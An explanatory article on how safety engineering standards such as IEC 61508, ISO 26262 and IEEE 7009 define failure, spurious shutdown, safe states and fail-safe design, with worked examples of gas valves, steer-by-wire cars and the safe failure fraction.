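# How safety engineering distinguishes shutdown from failure in autonomous systems

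## What engineers mean by failure, fault and shutdown

In safety engineering, a shutdown occurs when a machine or process stops running. A failure is the event in which an item loses the ability to perform a required function. Many automatic systems, from gas valves to driverless cars, are designed to stop when their sensors detect a danger. They also stop by mistake, or because a part has broken. Engineers therefore need rules for which stops count as failures, and they write those rules into safety standards, the published documents they use to design and assess such systems.

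The course notes *Failures and failure analysis*, which summarise a chapter of a textbook by the Norwegian reliability engineer Marvin Rausand, use as their main example a shutdown valve on a pipeline that feeds gas to a production plant. Hydraulic pressure holds the valve open. In an emergency the control system bleeds off the pressure and the valve shuts, stopping both the gas and production.

An operator who sees that the valve has closed and the plant has stopped does not yet know why. The plant may have been in real danger, in which case the valve did its job. A detector may have mistaken the sun's reflection for a fire, an example of a false alarm that Lundteigen and Rausand give in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. Or a part may have broken, causing the hydraulic line to leak and the valve to close without any signal.

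### Function, failure, fault and error

The valve is part of a safety-instrumented system. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, divides such a system into sensors, a logic solver (one or more computers, for example) and the items that act, such as valves or brakes. The plant that the system protects is the "equipment under control", and it is in a safe state when the risk is acceptable. A function is something an item has to do. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified danger arises. A demand is a real condition that requires this action. While the valve is open, it has two functions: to stay open, and to close on demand.

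A function usually comes with a performance requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes 16, the closing function has failed, even though the valve closed.

The other terms follow from that number. Suppose the valve should ideally close in 10 seconds, and friction slows it a little each year. When it takes 13 seconds, there is an error, a discrepancy between the actual value and the correct one, but the valve still meets its requirement. When the closing time passes 15 seconds, a failure occurs, which is an event at a specific time. The valve then has a fault, which is a state that lasts until someone repairs it.

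That date can be hard to find because the valve may stand open for months, and friction may push it past the limit without any visible change. Lundteigen and Rausand call a failure hidden if only a functional test or a real demand reveals it, and evident if monitoring reveals it.

A failure mode is the manner in which a failure occurs. The shutdown valve has several:

- It does not close on command, because of a broken spring, say, or sand in the valve cavity.
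- It closes too slowly.
- It closes but leaks, usually because corrosion or erosion has damaged the gate or the seat.
- It closes without a signal, after a leak in the hydraulic supply line.
- It does not reopen.

A valve with a broken spring can still stay open, so it has lost one function and kept the other. Electropedia, the online edition of the engineering vocabulary maintained by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, calls this a *partial failure* (2015).

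### The older definition and the current one

The IEC's 1990 volume on dependability defined failure as "the termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function" (IEC, 1990). Many textbooks still use this definition, although the IEC withdrew the volume in February 2015. Its replacement, IEC 60050-192, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required" (Electropedia, *failure*, 2015).

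Both versions define failure in terms of ability, so a machine on standby that can still operate has not failed. Electropedia's entry *availability* allows for idle time and standby time, when an item could operate but is not doing so.

The difference between the versions matters when the valve closes for no reason. Under the older wording, this is a failure only if it ends a required function. If the specification lists "stay open" as a function, the unneeded closure is a failure. If it lists only "close on demand", the answer is much less clear, since the valve can evidently still close. "As required" is broader and covers the whole specification. The 2010 definition in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, keeps the older wording and adds "operation of a functional unit in any way other than as required", which covers an unneeded closure. The definition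 is reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industrial-software body. Engineers can also write the unwanted act into the specification. On the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the presenters read out a standard's note under which a function may consist of behaviour to avoid.

The definition of fault also changed, which affects how deliberate stops are classified. The older text, as the OPC Foundation quotes it, excluded any inability to perform during preventive maintenance or other planned actions, or for lack of external resources. Closing the valve for a week's servicing therefore did not create a fault. The current text replaces this list of exclusions with a requirement that the inability be "due to an internal state" (Electropedia, *fault*, 2015), which excludes a pump that has lost its electricity supply. Electropedia now places preventive maintenance, along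 with internal faults, under the wider term "down state", so an item can be down without having failed. An item that cannot perform for any reason, internal or external, is in a "disabled state" (Electropedia, 2024).

Software fits the older definition badly because a program with a bug never had the ability it is supposed to have lost. The IEC's lighting vocabulary still uses the older wording, and Electropedia's entry *failure* (2020) adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. The newer vocabulary covers software. A fault may come from a deficiency in specification or design, with no earlier failure of the item itself. Electropedia's software example of a failure mode is a timeout that runs out earlier than required, which is also a kind of unneeded stop.

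Other fields define failure differently. In control engineering, IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* uses "failure" only for a permanent interruption and calls an intermittent irregularity a malfunction. Under one definition in *Failure (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, a system fails when it does not perform a required function within specified limits, even if it has not lost the ability to do so.

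### Demand and stop

A stop is correct only if there was a demand for it. According to Rausand, a safety-instrumented system must act when a predefined demand occurs and must not act when there is none. Since the system can either stop or not stop, with or without a demand, there are four possible combinations.

| | The system stops the process | The system does not stop the process |
|---|---|---|
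| **Demand** | Correct shutdown, or real trip | Missed shutdown, or failure on demand |
| **No demand** | Spurious trip | Normal operation |

A missed shutdown breaks the first duty and a spurious trip breaks the second. A correct shutdown breaks neither, however much production it costs.

Some shutdowns do not fit the table neatly. If a flame detector reacts to a welder's torch, the flame is real and the detector has worked as built, but nobody wanted the plant to stop. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a real but unintended demand, and they count it as a false demand when calculating how often a system trips spuriously. An operator deliberately stopping a machine does not fit either, because the table describes what the automatic system does. The oil and gas definition of *Trip* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, lists manual shutdown separately from real and spurious trips.

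Failure mode names can also be misleading. According to IADC Lexicon's *Spurious Trip*, an entry recorded as a "spurious stop" for some equipment may be a real trip or a spurious one, depending on the cause. Counting every such entry as a false alarm can therefore make the total too high.

Normal operation can hide a fault. A valve with a broken spring and a healthy valve look identical for as long as nothing happens.

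The word "predefined" is a problem because engineers have to decide in advance which conditions count as demands. If a danger arises that nobody listed, the system will not respond, even though it meets its specification. Under the current IEC definition, the omission can still count as a fault, because a fault can originate in the specification.

### Component, safety function and process

People can disagree about whether a stop was a failure because they are judging different things. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that everyday language does not. In a spurious operation, a single component activates without a demand. In a spurious trip, the system carries out its whole safety function without a demand. In a spurious shutdown, the process partly or fully stops without a demand,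 whatever the cause.

One event does not always lead to the next. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pipeline protection system with four pressure sensors, of which two must report high pressure before the system acts, and two valves, either of which can block the pipe. A single sensor that wrongly reports high pressure does not make the system act, but a single valve that closes by itself stops the flow. The table below applies the three levels to a similar system with an added flame detector that can trip it alone.

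| What happens | Component | Safety function | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure passes its limit and the valves close | All parts work | Acts correctly | Stops, for good reason |
| One sensor wrongly reports high pressure | Spurious operation | Does not act | Keeps running |
| Sunlight sets off the flame detector | Spurious operation, nothing broken | Spurious trip | Spurious shutdown |
| A hydraulic leak closes one valve | A part has failed | Spurious trip | Spurious shutdown |
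| Springs break in both open valves | Both valves have a fault | Cannot act on a demand | Keeps running |
| A pump in the plant breaks down | All safety parts work | Does not act | Spurious shutdown |

The broken springs leave the plant without protection while the process runs normally, whereas the broken pump stops production but leaves the safety system fully working.

The hydraulic leak is harder to judge, because a part failed but the plant went into the state its designers intended. Such cases are common. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016), in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, note that most such systems shut the process down in response to certain failures of their own parts or a loss of power, as well as to real danger. As a result, they tend to stop the process when nothing is wrong with it. A maintenance engineer would say the leak caused a failure, and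 the designer could fairly answer that the system behaved as intended. Both are right, the engineer about the part and the designer about the system.

### Safety, reliability and availability

A stop can put safety, reliability or availability at risk. IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) gives the example of a car, in which an engine that cuts out on starting is unwelcome but not dangerous, whereas a wheel that falls off at high speed is dangerous. Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Availability is the share of time in which a system can deliver its service. A plant that should run all 8,760 hours of the year but loses 12 hours to each of two spurious trips is available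 for 8,736 hours, or 99.7 per cent of the time.

Safety and availability can differ completely. A gas valve that has jammed shut protects the plant downstream from the gas but stops production. A valve that has jammed open allows full production until an emergency, when it cannot close. Engineers therefore need to specify which function they mean when they describe availability, because the jammed-open valve is fully available for supplying gas but unavailable for shutting it off.

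Two sources that the oil and gas industry relies on classify the spurious trip differently. IEC 61508 classes it as a safe failure, one that puts the equipment into a safe state without need. OREDA, a collection of reliability data on offshore equipment, classes it as a critical failure, the same category as a valve that will not close in an emergency. *Failures and failure analysis* explains that OREDA counts keeping up production, when it is safe to do so, as part of the equipment's required function. IEC 61508 sorts failures by their effect on the safety function, and a valve that closes too readily is still able to close.

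## What a safe state is and how a system reaches it

IEC 61508 can class an unneeded valve closure as a safe failure only because a closed valve leaves the plant in a safe state. Hardly anyone would dispute that a gas valve is safe when closed. The safe state is harder to identify for a drone in a mine or a car on a motorway, because stopping there can create a new danger. The main standards allow for such cases because they define safe states and fail-safe design by risk and do not require the equipment to stop.

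### Three definitions compared

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. IEC 61508 defines it the same way for the equipment under control, and safety there means freedom from unacceptable risk. A plant running normally at an acceptable risk is therefore already in a safe state. Some safety functions exist only to keep it there, and IEC 61508 calls them continuous-mode functions because they act all the time rather than on demand. *Safe vs Dangerous*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, adds that a trip takes a system to "a" safe state, since there may be several.

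ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that grew out of IEC 61508, defines a safe state more narrowly. According to FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, the standard defines it as an "operating mode, in case of a failure," that carries no unreasonable level of risk. The standard's examples of operating modes include "system off", "system active" and "degraded operation", so a vehicle function can keep running in its safe state. Read literally, the definition excludes a vehicle with nothing wrong with it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a broader definition, in which a system is in a safe state whenever it poses no unreasonable risk, with or without a fault.

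The 1993 edition of the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882, *System Safety Program Requirements* (Department of Defense, 1993), defines fail-safe as a design feature that keeps the system safe or, after a failure, makes it "revert to a state which will not cause a mishap". A mishap includes damage to equipment, property or the environment, whereas harm in ISO 26262 means only injury to people. An emergency stop that wrecks the vehicle but hurts nobody could therefore end in a safe state under ISO 26262 and still be a mishap under MIL-STD-882.

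| | Must the equipment stop? | Does normal operation qualify? | How long must the state last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IEC 61508**, safe state | No | Yes, if the risk is acceptable | No set period |
| **ISO 26262**, safe state | No | Not on a literal reading | No set period |
| **MIL-STD-882C**, fail-safe | No | Yes, if the system "remains safe" | No set period |

Some definitions do require the system to stop. NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes "a mode of termination of system functions that prevents damage". ISO's software quality standard, quoted in arc42's *fail safe*, allows a "safe operating mode" instead. So two engineers may both call a design fail-safe but disagree about whether it should switch itself off.

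The missing time period matters because a safe state has to last until the danger has passed or someone has dealt with the fault, and some states cannot last that long. For example, a drone with eight minutes of battery left can hover safely for eight minutes at most.

### From fault to restart

Stolte and colleagues use the example of a steer-by-wire car, where electronics control the steering without needing a mechanical link to the driver. Two motors, A and B, push the steering rack, and a control unit divides the work between them. A fault in motor A could make it push the wheels to the left.

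The control unit first has to detect the fault, perhaps by comparing the wheel angle with the angle it requested. Detecting a fault is easier in a motor than in software that recognises objects, because the software can give a wrong answer without any error signal. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing such an AI component with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify. The monitor triggers the safe state when the component goes outside its permitted behaviour.

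The next step is to decide whether the fault is real and how to respond. Engineers often give this decision to a separate system because the normal controller is built to keep the equipment running. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a dedicated safety system for ATLAS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The system can override routine control and put equipment into a safe state.

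The action may be simple. Here the control unit cuts motor A's torque (turning force) to zero. Some equipment, including much railway signalling, needs no decision or command because losing power is enough to move it to the safe state.

The system then has to stay in the safe state. If motor A's fault comes and goes, a controller that switched the motor back on at every good reading would make the car swerve repeatedly. Some of the textbooks that Stolte and colleagues reviewed therefore require a fail-safe system to remain in its safe state until someone takes a further measure, such as an external reset.

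Restarting needs its own check because a new danger may have appeared after the original one passed. Opening the gate of a fenced robot cell stops the robot. Closing it should allow a restart but not trigger one, because someone may still be inside. A person who can see the whole cell should give the restart command. The collider has a similar system on a much larger scale, which interlocks people's access with the state of the accelerator.

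### How much time the system has

All of this has to happen before the fault hurts anyone. In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If this interval is 200 milliseconds for the steering fault, the car could be in the next lane after that time. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it travels 6 metres in 200 milliseconds.

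Suppose also that detection takes 20 ms and the reaction, from the decision to zero torque, takes 80 ms. The car reaches its safe state after 20 + 80 = 100 ms, with 100 ms to spare. If detection takes 150 ms, the same reaction ends at 230 ms.

| Time after the fault | Detection takes 20 ms | Detection takes 150 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Motor A starts pushing left | Motor A starts pushing left |
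| 20 ms | Control unit detects the fault | Fault still undetected |
| 100 ms | Safe state reached | Fault still undetected |
| 150 ms | Safe state held | Control unit detects the fault |
| 200 ms | Safe state held | Hazardous event possible |
| 230 ms | Safe state held | Safe state reached, 30 ms too late |

In the slow case, every safety mechanism works and the motor shuts off, but the design still fails because the shutdown comes too late. If the reaction takes 80 ms, detection can take at most 120 ms.

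Repeated diagnostic checks can cause a 150 ms delay even when the electronics are fast. If a check runs every 50 ms and requires three bad readings in a row, a fault that begins just after one check will go undetected for almost 150 ms. Engineers require repeated readings so that brief electrical noise does not shut the motor off. Requiring two readings would reduce detection time to 100 ms and the total to 180 ms, leaving only 20 ms to spare. A single reading would be faster but would cause more unneeded shutdowns.

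### Choosing a safe state, or having none

With motor A off, the car could carry on as normal, slow down, pull over or stop in its lane. Designers have to compare the risk in each state, the time needed to reach it, the parts that still work, and how long the car could stay there. They usually rank the options in advance, so that the system takes the best one it can still reach.

The best choice also depends on what went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. Its designers chose to have it retrace its path and land at home after a failure, so it must still avoid the walls, the equipment and any people on the way. The paper also describes a French Army robotics challenge in which a robot should stop and warn its operator when it cannot navigate,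 but turn back when it loses communication. It is still an open question how to guarantee such behaviour.

The transition to a safe state must also be safe, as Sakharov points out about the collider. Its magnets store on the order of 10 gigajoules, roughly the energy released by 2.4 tonnes of TNT. Protection systems have to remove this energy in a controlled way, because operators cannot eliminate it by pressing a switch. A badly managed shutdown could cause the damage it was supposed to prevent.

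Sometimes a system can't reach a safe state. A robot that balances on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. The designer can add backup parts so that the robot keeps its balance after a fault, or keep people out of the area where it could fall. The system can also enter a temporary mode, which ISO 26262 calls emergency operation, that keeps the risk down until a safe state becomes available. ISO is developing a standard for dynamically stable robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, which *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, lists among the standards on physical safety.

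If a system cannot reach a safe state, it can only take the least dangerous option, and engineers should be careful about calling the result safe. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, separates the safe state from the minimal risk condition, the stopped condition that a driverless car tries to reach when it cannot finish a trip. Stolte and colleagues conclude that the risk in this condition may still be higher than is acceptable. IEEE's online explainer *Fail-safe Systems* is stricter, requiring behaviour after a fault to be at least as safe as normal operation. A car stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway would probably not meet that requirement.

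A system can also develop a fault that nobody planned for. During tests at the collider in September 2008, an electrical fault grew into an arc that caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov notes that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of fail-safe, as Stolte and colleagues report it, allows for this problem by limiting the term to a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

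### What still works after a fault

Engineers have several words for how a system behaves after a fault, and they do not use them consistently. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors expect a fail-operational system to keep working only until it reaches a defined state, while others expect it to carry on as if nothing had happened. Their own scheme gives each combination of faults a score:

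- 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function;
- −1 otherwise.

A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it still performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and fail-degraded if it performs less well. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe, and one that scores −1 is fail-unsafe. The table applies the scheme to a car that needs 100 newton-metres (N·m) of steering torque and has just shut off motor A.

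| What motor B can supply | Score | The steering system is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N·m | 1 | Fail-operational |
| 60 N·m, enough to drive safely at low speed | 1 | Fail-degraded |
| 5 N·m, with the car already stopped and its brakes on | 0 | Fail-safe |
| 5 N·m, with the car at full speed | −1 | Fail-unsafe |

In the top two rows, motor A itself is fail-safe because it has stopped performing its function and entered a harmless condition. Whether that condition is harmless depends on motor B. Fail-safe parts can therefore make up a fail-operational system, and such systems are commonly built this way.

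A fail-silent component produces no output after a failure. Many authors treat this as one way of being fail-safe, and it suits a component with a backup, because the backup can take over without interference from wrong signals. Stolte and colleagues left the term out of their scheme, arguing that sudden silence from a part that should always be active also carries information, and other systems may react to it. Aviation has a related term, fail-passive, for a landing system that disconnects without disturbing the aircraft's path.

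### Harm without a failure

Everything so far begins with a fault, but a car can also hit someone while all its parts work as specified. Suppose an automatic braking system has a camera that recognises pedestrians at 40 metres in heavy rain, as its specification states. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 10 metres before the brakes act and then needs about 45 metres to stop, or 55 metres in total. If a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 50 km/h when it hits them.

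ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition, and there is none here. A diagnostic check would find nothing, so the fault-tolerant time interval would never begin. Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as "correct but inadequate function". The underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency, which may be a performance limit, like the camera's range in rain, or a specification gap, such as a situation nobody thought to include. Since the IEC's current vocabulary can count a specification gap as a fault, engineers in the two traditions may describe the same collision differently.

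The remedy is for the car to detect the situation instead of a broken part. If it detects heavy rain and slows to 75 km/h, it needs about 39 metres to stop and can avoid the pedestrian. Driving at 75 km/h is then its safe state, although nothing has failed and the car is still moving. The broader definition from Stolte and colleagues covers this case, but ISO 26262's does not, because it applies only after a failure.

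### IEEE 7009 and autonomous systems

The engineering association IEEE (2024) has published a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, IEEE 7009-2024. It sets out a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper on the project, its members thought a standard was necessary because such systems work in environments that change unpredictably, and can fail from an inadequate model of the environment as well as from worn parts.

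When IEEE authorised its *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* in 2017, it expected to finish in October 2019, but the standard appeared in July 2024. The 2017 scope also included procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong". The published scope no longer mentions a scale, which is a pity because buyers could have used one to compare robots.

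Wallace, in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, describes the standard's method as a "requirement-based framework". Wallace chairs the working group, which also released a list of the literature it had collected. Version 2.1 has 505 entries:

- 365 systematic syntheses of earlier research
- 70 empirical studies
- 44 standards, including parts of IEC 61508
- 20 summaries
- 6 entries on operational systems

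The list is useful for tracing the field, but it is weaker evidence for the standard than its size suggests. Wallace warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the text. Some entries belong to a later extension, and the list had only 322 entries in June 2023, a few months before the ballot on the standard began. The group released an updated file of the *7009X Evidence Base* (2025) in January 2025.

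IEEE 7009 has a wider reach than the older standards, covering autonomous systems in any sector. ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, and IEC 61508 covers safety functions in all kinds of electronic systems without focusing on autonomy. The IEEE catalogue indexes IEEE 7009 under "anomalous behavior" as well as failure, which suggests that it also covers systems that behave strangely when no part has broken.

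The published scope of IEEE 7009 sets no acceptable level of risk, time limit or preferred safe state, and a single answer could hardly suit both a mine drone and a steering motor. A designer who follows the standard still has to work out time limits such as the 200 ms, choose between landing and flying home, and decide who may authorise a restart. The sector's own standards can help where they exist.

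The extension, IEEE P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, will define capabilities that help an operator intervene when a system in service behaves anomalously. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024 and lists it as active.

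## How functional safety standards separate safe from dangerous failures

IEC 61508 sorts the failures of a safety system by their effect on the safety function. The current edition dates from 2010 and has four classes:

- A safe failure makes the safety function act without a demand, or makes that more likely.
- A dangerous failure stops the safety function from acting when needed, or makes it less likely to act correctly.
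- A no-effect failure occurs in a part that helps to carry out the safety function, but has no direct effect on that function.
- A no-part failure occurs in a component that plays no role in the safety function, such as a lamp that lights up a label.

Analog Devices points out that a failure can belong to only one class. "Safe" therefore covers only failures that push the equipment towards its safe state, not those that have no effect. Rail engineers similarly divide failures into right-side and wrong-side.

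Many engineers dislike the term "safe failure." According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook extract, there is nothing safe about a nuisance trip. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) write in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that a safe failure at an oil or gas plant can lead to lost production, emissions from burning off gas, and a restart with its own hazards.

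Whether a failure is safe or dangerous also depends on what the part is for. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which reproduces definitions from the oil and gas report ISO/TR 12489, gives the example of a valve that will not close. This failure is dangerous only if a safety system needs to close the valve, and the distinction does not apply to a valve on a warehouse shelf. Hauge and colleagues make the same point about a loss of hydraulic pressure, which is a safe failure if pressure holds the valve open, because the valve then closes, but a dangerous one if the valve needs pressure to close.

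### Detected and undetected failures

Engineers then divide both safe and dangerous failures by whether the equipment's automatic self-tests, called diagnostics, detect them. This gives four categories: safe detected (SD), safe undetected (SU), dangerous detected (DD) and dangerous undetected (DU).

Dangerous undetected (DU) failures do the most harm because they stay hidden, on average for half the interval between tests. When staff discover in a yearly test that a valve cannot close, it has been in that state for about six months on average.

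The term "safe undetected" is confusing. Hauge and colleagues interpret a safe detected failure as one that diagnostics or staff catch before it causes a trip, and a safe undetected failure as one that trips the component. A failure that closes a valve and shuts down the plant is therefore "safe undetected", even though people on site know about it within seconds.

Lundteigen and Rausand classify a shutdown valve's failure modes as follows. The last column gives the reason for each classification in terms of the valve's closing function.

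| Failure mode | Class | Effect on the closing function |
|---|---|---|
| Does not close on command | DU | The valve cannot stop the gas, and nothing reports it |
| Leaks when closed | DU | Some gas still gets through |
| Closes without a signal | SU | The valve acts without a demand |
| Does not reopen | SU | The plant stays in its safe state |
| Leaks to the surroundings | SD | The valve can still close |

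A valve that closes too slowly would also be DU.

The classification in the last row is debatable. Gas leaking out of the valve can start a fire, so the failure is safe only as far as closing is concerned. The leak also does not obviously make the valve more likely to close, so "no effect" might fit the 2010 wording better.

Sources also differ on what counts as detection. The December 1997 text of the standard's first edition, IEC (1997), counted failures found by periodic tests or by operators as detected. Lundteigen and Rausand describe detected failures as those found by online diagnostics. The safety consultancy exida calls failures "detected" if automatic tests find them and "revealed" if people do. The choice of definition affects the figures because the standard treats detected dangerous failures much more leniently than undetected ones.

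### The safe failure fraction

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. To qualify for a level, a design must pass two hardware checks. The first calculates how likely random hardware failures are to disable the safety function. The second applies rules called architectural constraints, which limit the level according to how many backup parts the design has and how its parts tend to fail.

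The measure of how parts tend to fail is the safe failure fraction (SFF):

SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Each term is a failure rate. Dangerous detected failures count in the design's favour because the standard assumes that staff will repair them immediately and that something else will protect the plant until then. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) gives the example of a system that acts when two of its three sensors agree. If the diagnostics find a fault in one sensor, the system can switch to acting on either of the other two. The assumption does not hold if nobody responds to the alarm and the system carries on as before.

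Suppose a pressure sensor has 600 safe failures, 250 dangerous detected failures and 150 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours of operation. Its safe failure fraction (SFF) is (600 + 250) ÷ 1,000 = 85 per cent.

If the designer then adds a poor-quality part that causes another 1,000 safe failures per billion hours, each one an unneeded trip, the SFF rises to (1,600 + 250) ÷ 2,000 = 92.5 per cent. The sensor still has 150 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, or about one every 760 years of operation. It is no better at detecting high pressure, and it stops the plant more often.

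The higher score can raise the level the design may claim. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Architectural Constraints* reproduces the standard's table for complex equipment, which bases that level on the SFF and hardware fault tolerance. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous failures a group of parts can have and still perform its safety function. A single sensor has a tolerance of 0. Two sensors have a tolerance of 1 if either can trip the system alone.

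| SFF | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or above | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

This table is for "type B" equipment, which usually includes anything with application software. "Type A" equipment has well-understood failure modes and good failure data, and can usually qualify for one level higher.

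If the pressure sensor is type B, an SFF of 85 per cent limits it to SIL 1 when used alone, so a plant that needs SIL 2 has to install a second sensor. At 92.5 per cent, one sensor is enough, so the poor-quality part saves the buyer the cost of a second one. A manufacturer that removed the part to prevent unneeded trips would lose the SIL 2 rating.

A designer could instead improve the self-tests to catch 100 of the 150 hidden failures. The table below compares the three designs and lists their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect.

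| Sensor | Safe | DD | DU | SFF | Diagnostic coverage | Level for one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 250 | 150 | 85% | 62.5% | SIL 1 |
| With the poor-quality part | 1,600 | 250 | 150 | 92.5% | 62.5% | SIL 2 |
| With better self-tests | 600 | 350 | 50 | 95% | 87.5% | SIL 2 |

The better self-tests cut the hidden dangerous failures by two thirds, but the architectural constraints give that sensor the same safety integrity level as the one with the poor-quality part. Lundteigen and Rausand noticed in 2006 that designers could raise the safe failure fraction (SFF) by adding safe failures. They thought this was probably not the intent of the standard and might not be good engineering practice.

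### What changed in 2010

The first edition, published in 1998, had only two classes of failure. A dangerous failure had the potential to put the safety system in a "hazardous or fail-to-function state". All other failures counted as safe, including those with no effect.

This made the SFF even easier to raise. Suppose the extra 1,000 failures came from a lamp on the sensor's casing. On a literal reading of the 1998 definition, they would count as safe failures and raise the SFF to 92.5 per cent. The 2010 edition classes them as no-part failures and leaves them out of the calculation, so the SFF stays at 85 per cent and the sensor at SIL 1. According to Analog Devices, the committee added the no-effect class to stop irrelevant circuitry from influencing the result.

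The change had a precedent in PDS, a reliability method widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Hauge and colleagues, who wrote its handbook, found the original definition of safe failure "somewhat unclear" because it could include both unneeded trips and failures that affected nothing important. PDS therefore classed the harmless failures separately as non-critical and left them out of the SFF. *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications*, from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind the method, notes that the draft second edition of IEC 61508 took the same approach.

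The first edition may have been written with only unneeded trips in mind. A note in the 1997 text, which makes little sense if applied to a lamp, says that a safe hardware failure is less likely to cause "an erroneous shutdown" in a system with several channels.

The 2010 edition solved only part of the problem, because failures that trip the plant unnecessarily still count as safe and raise the SFF.

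### The case for keeping the measure

Supporters of the architectural constraints argue that a probability calculation alone can give too much credit to a simple design. The original pressure sensor shows why. If staff test it once a year, the average probability that a hidden failure will stop it responding to a demand is:

150 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00066

This is within the SIL 3 range of 0.0001 to 0.001 for systems that rarely face a demand. One sensor with no backup could therefore qualify for the second-highest level on the calculation alone.

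Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) give several reasons to doubt such a figure. The calculation covers only random hardware failures and usually ignores software. The analyst may have overlooked a failure mode, and the failure rates themselves are uncertain. The constraints limit the sensor to SIL 1 however good the calculated figure is. According to exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints*, without such limits someone could even claim that a single set of equipment had reduced a risk by a factor of ten million.

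A design must also pass a separate check on its calculated probability of dangerous failure, so a high SFF cannot make up for a poor result there. A manufacturer that adds unneeded trips makes only the SFF check easier to pass.

Designers with extensive field data on a product can avoid using the safe failure fraction (SFF) by following Route 2H, one of two routes in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. This route requires a stated level of statistical confidence as well as a single estimate. The version of IEC 61511 that Lundteigen and Rausand examined in 2006 also set the required fault tolerance for sensors and valves without using the SFF.

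Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) asked in the subtitle of *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* whether the constraints have the intended effect. In later course slides, they asked whether such fixed rules could be "a false comfort", but still considered the constraints useful for preserving good practice.

These arguments are good reasons to limit how much anyone can claim for a single device, but weaker reasons to count unneeded trips in its favour. Diagnostic coverage, which the machinery standard ISO 13849 uses, would be higher for the sensor with better self-tests, but the poor-quality part would not raise it for the other sensor.

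### Disputed cases

Both the safe and the dangerous class include failures that only change the probability of an event. Analog Devices believes the committee added this wording for systems with backup channels, where one failure may leave the safety function working but with less protection. The wording has caused arguments about much smaller parts.

One disputed case is a failed diagnostic. If the pressure sensor's self-tests stop working, the sensor can still respond to high pressure, so the failure seems to have no direct effect on the safety function. But the 250 dangerous failures per billion hours that the self-tests would have caught now go undetected, raising the rate of undetected dangerous failures from 150 to 400 per billion hours. The failed diagnostic could therefore be classed as dangerous. Analog Devices favours "no effect". exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum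 Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), a position paper published the same year as the standard's second edition, states that the definitions "lack clarity" and puts this case in a separate class, the annunciation failure.

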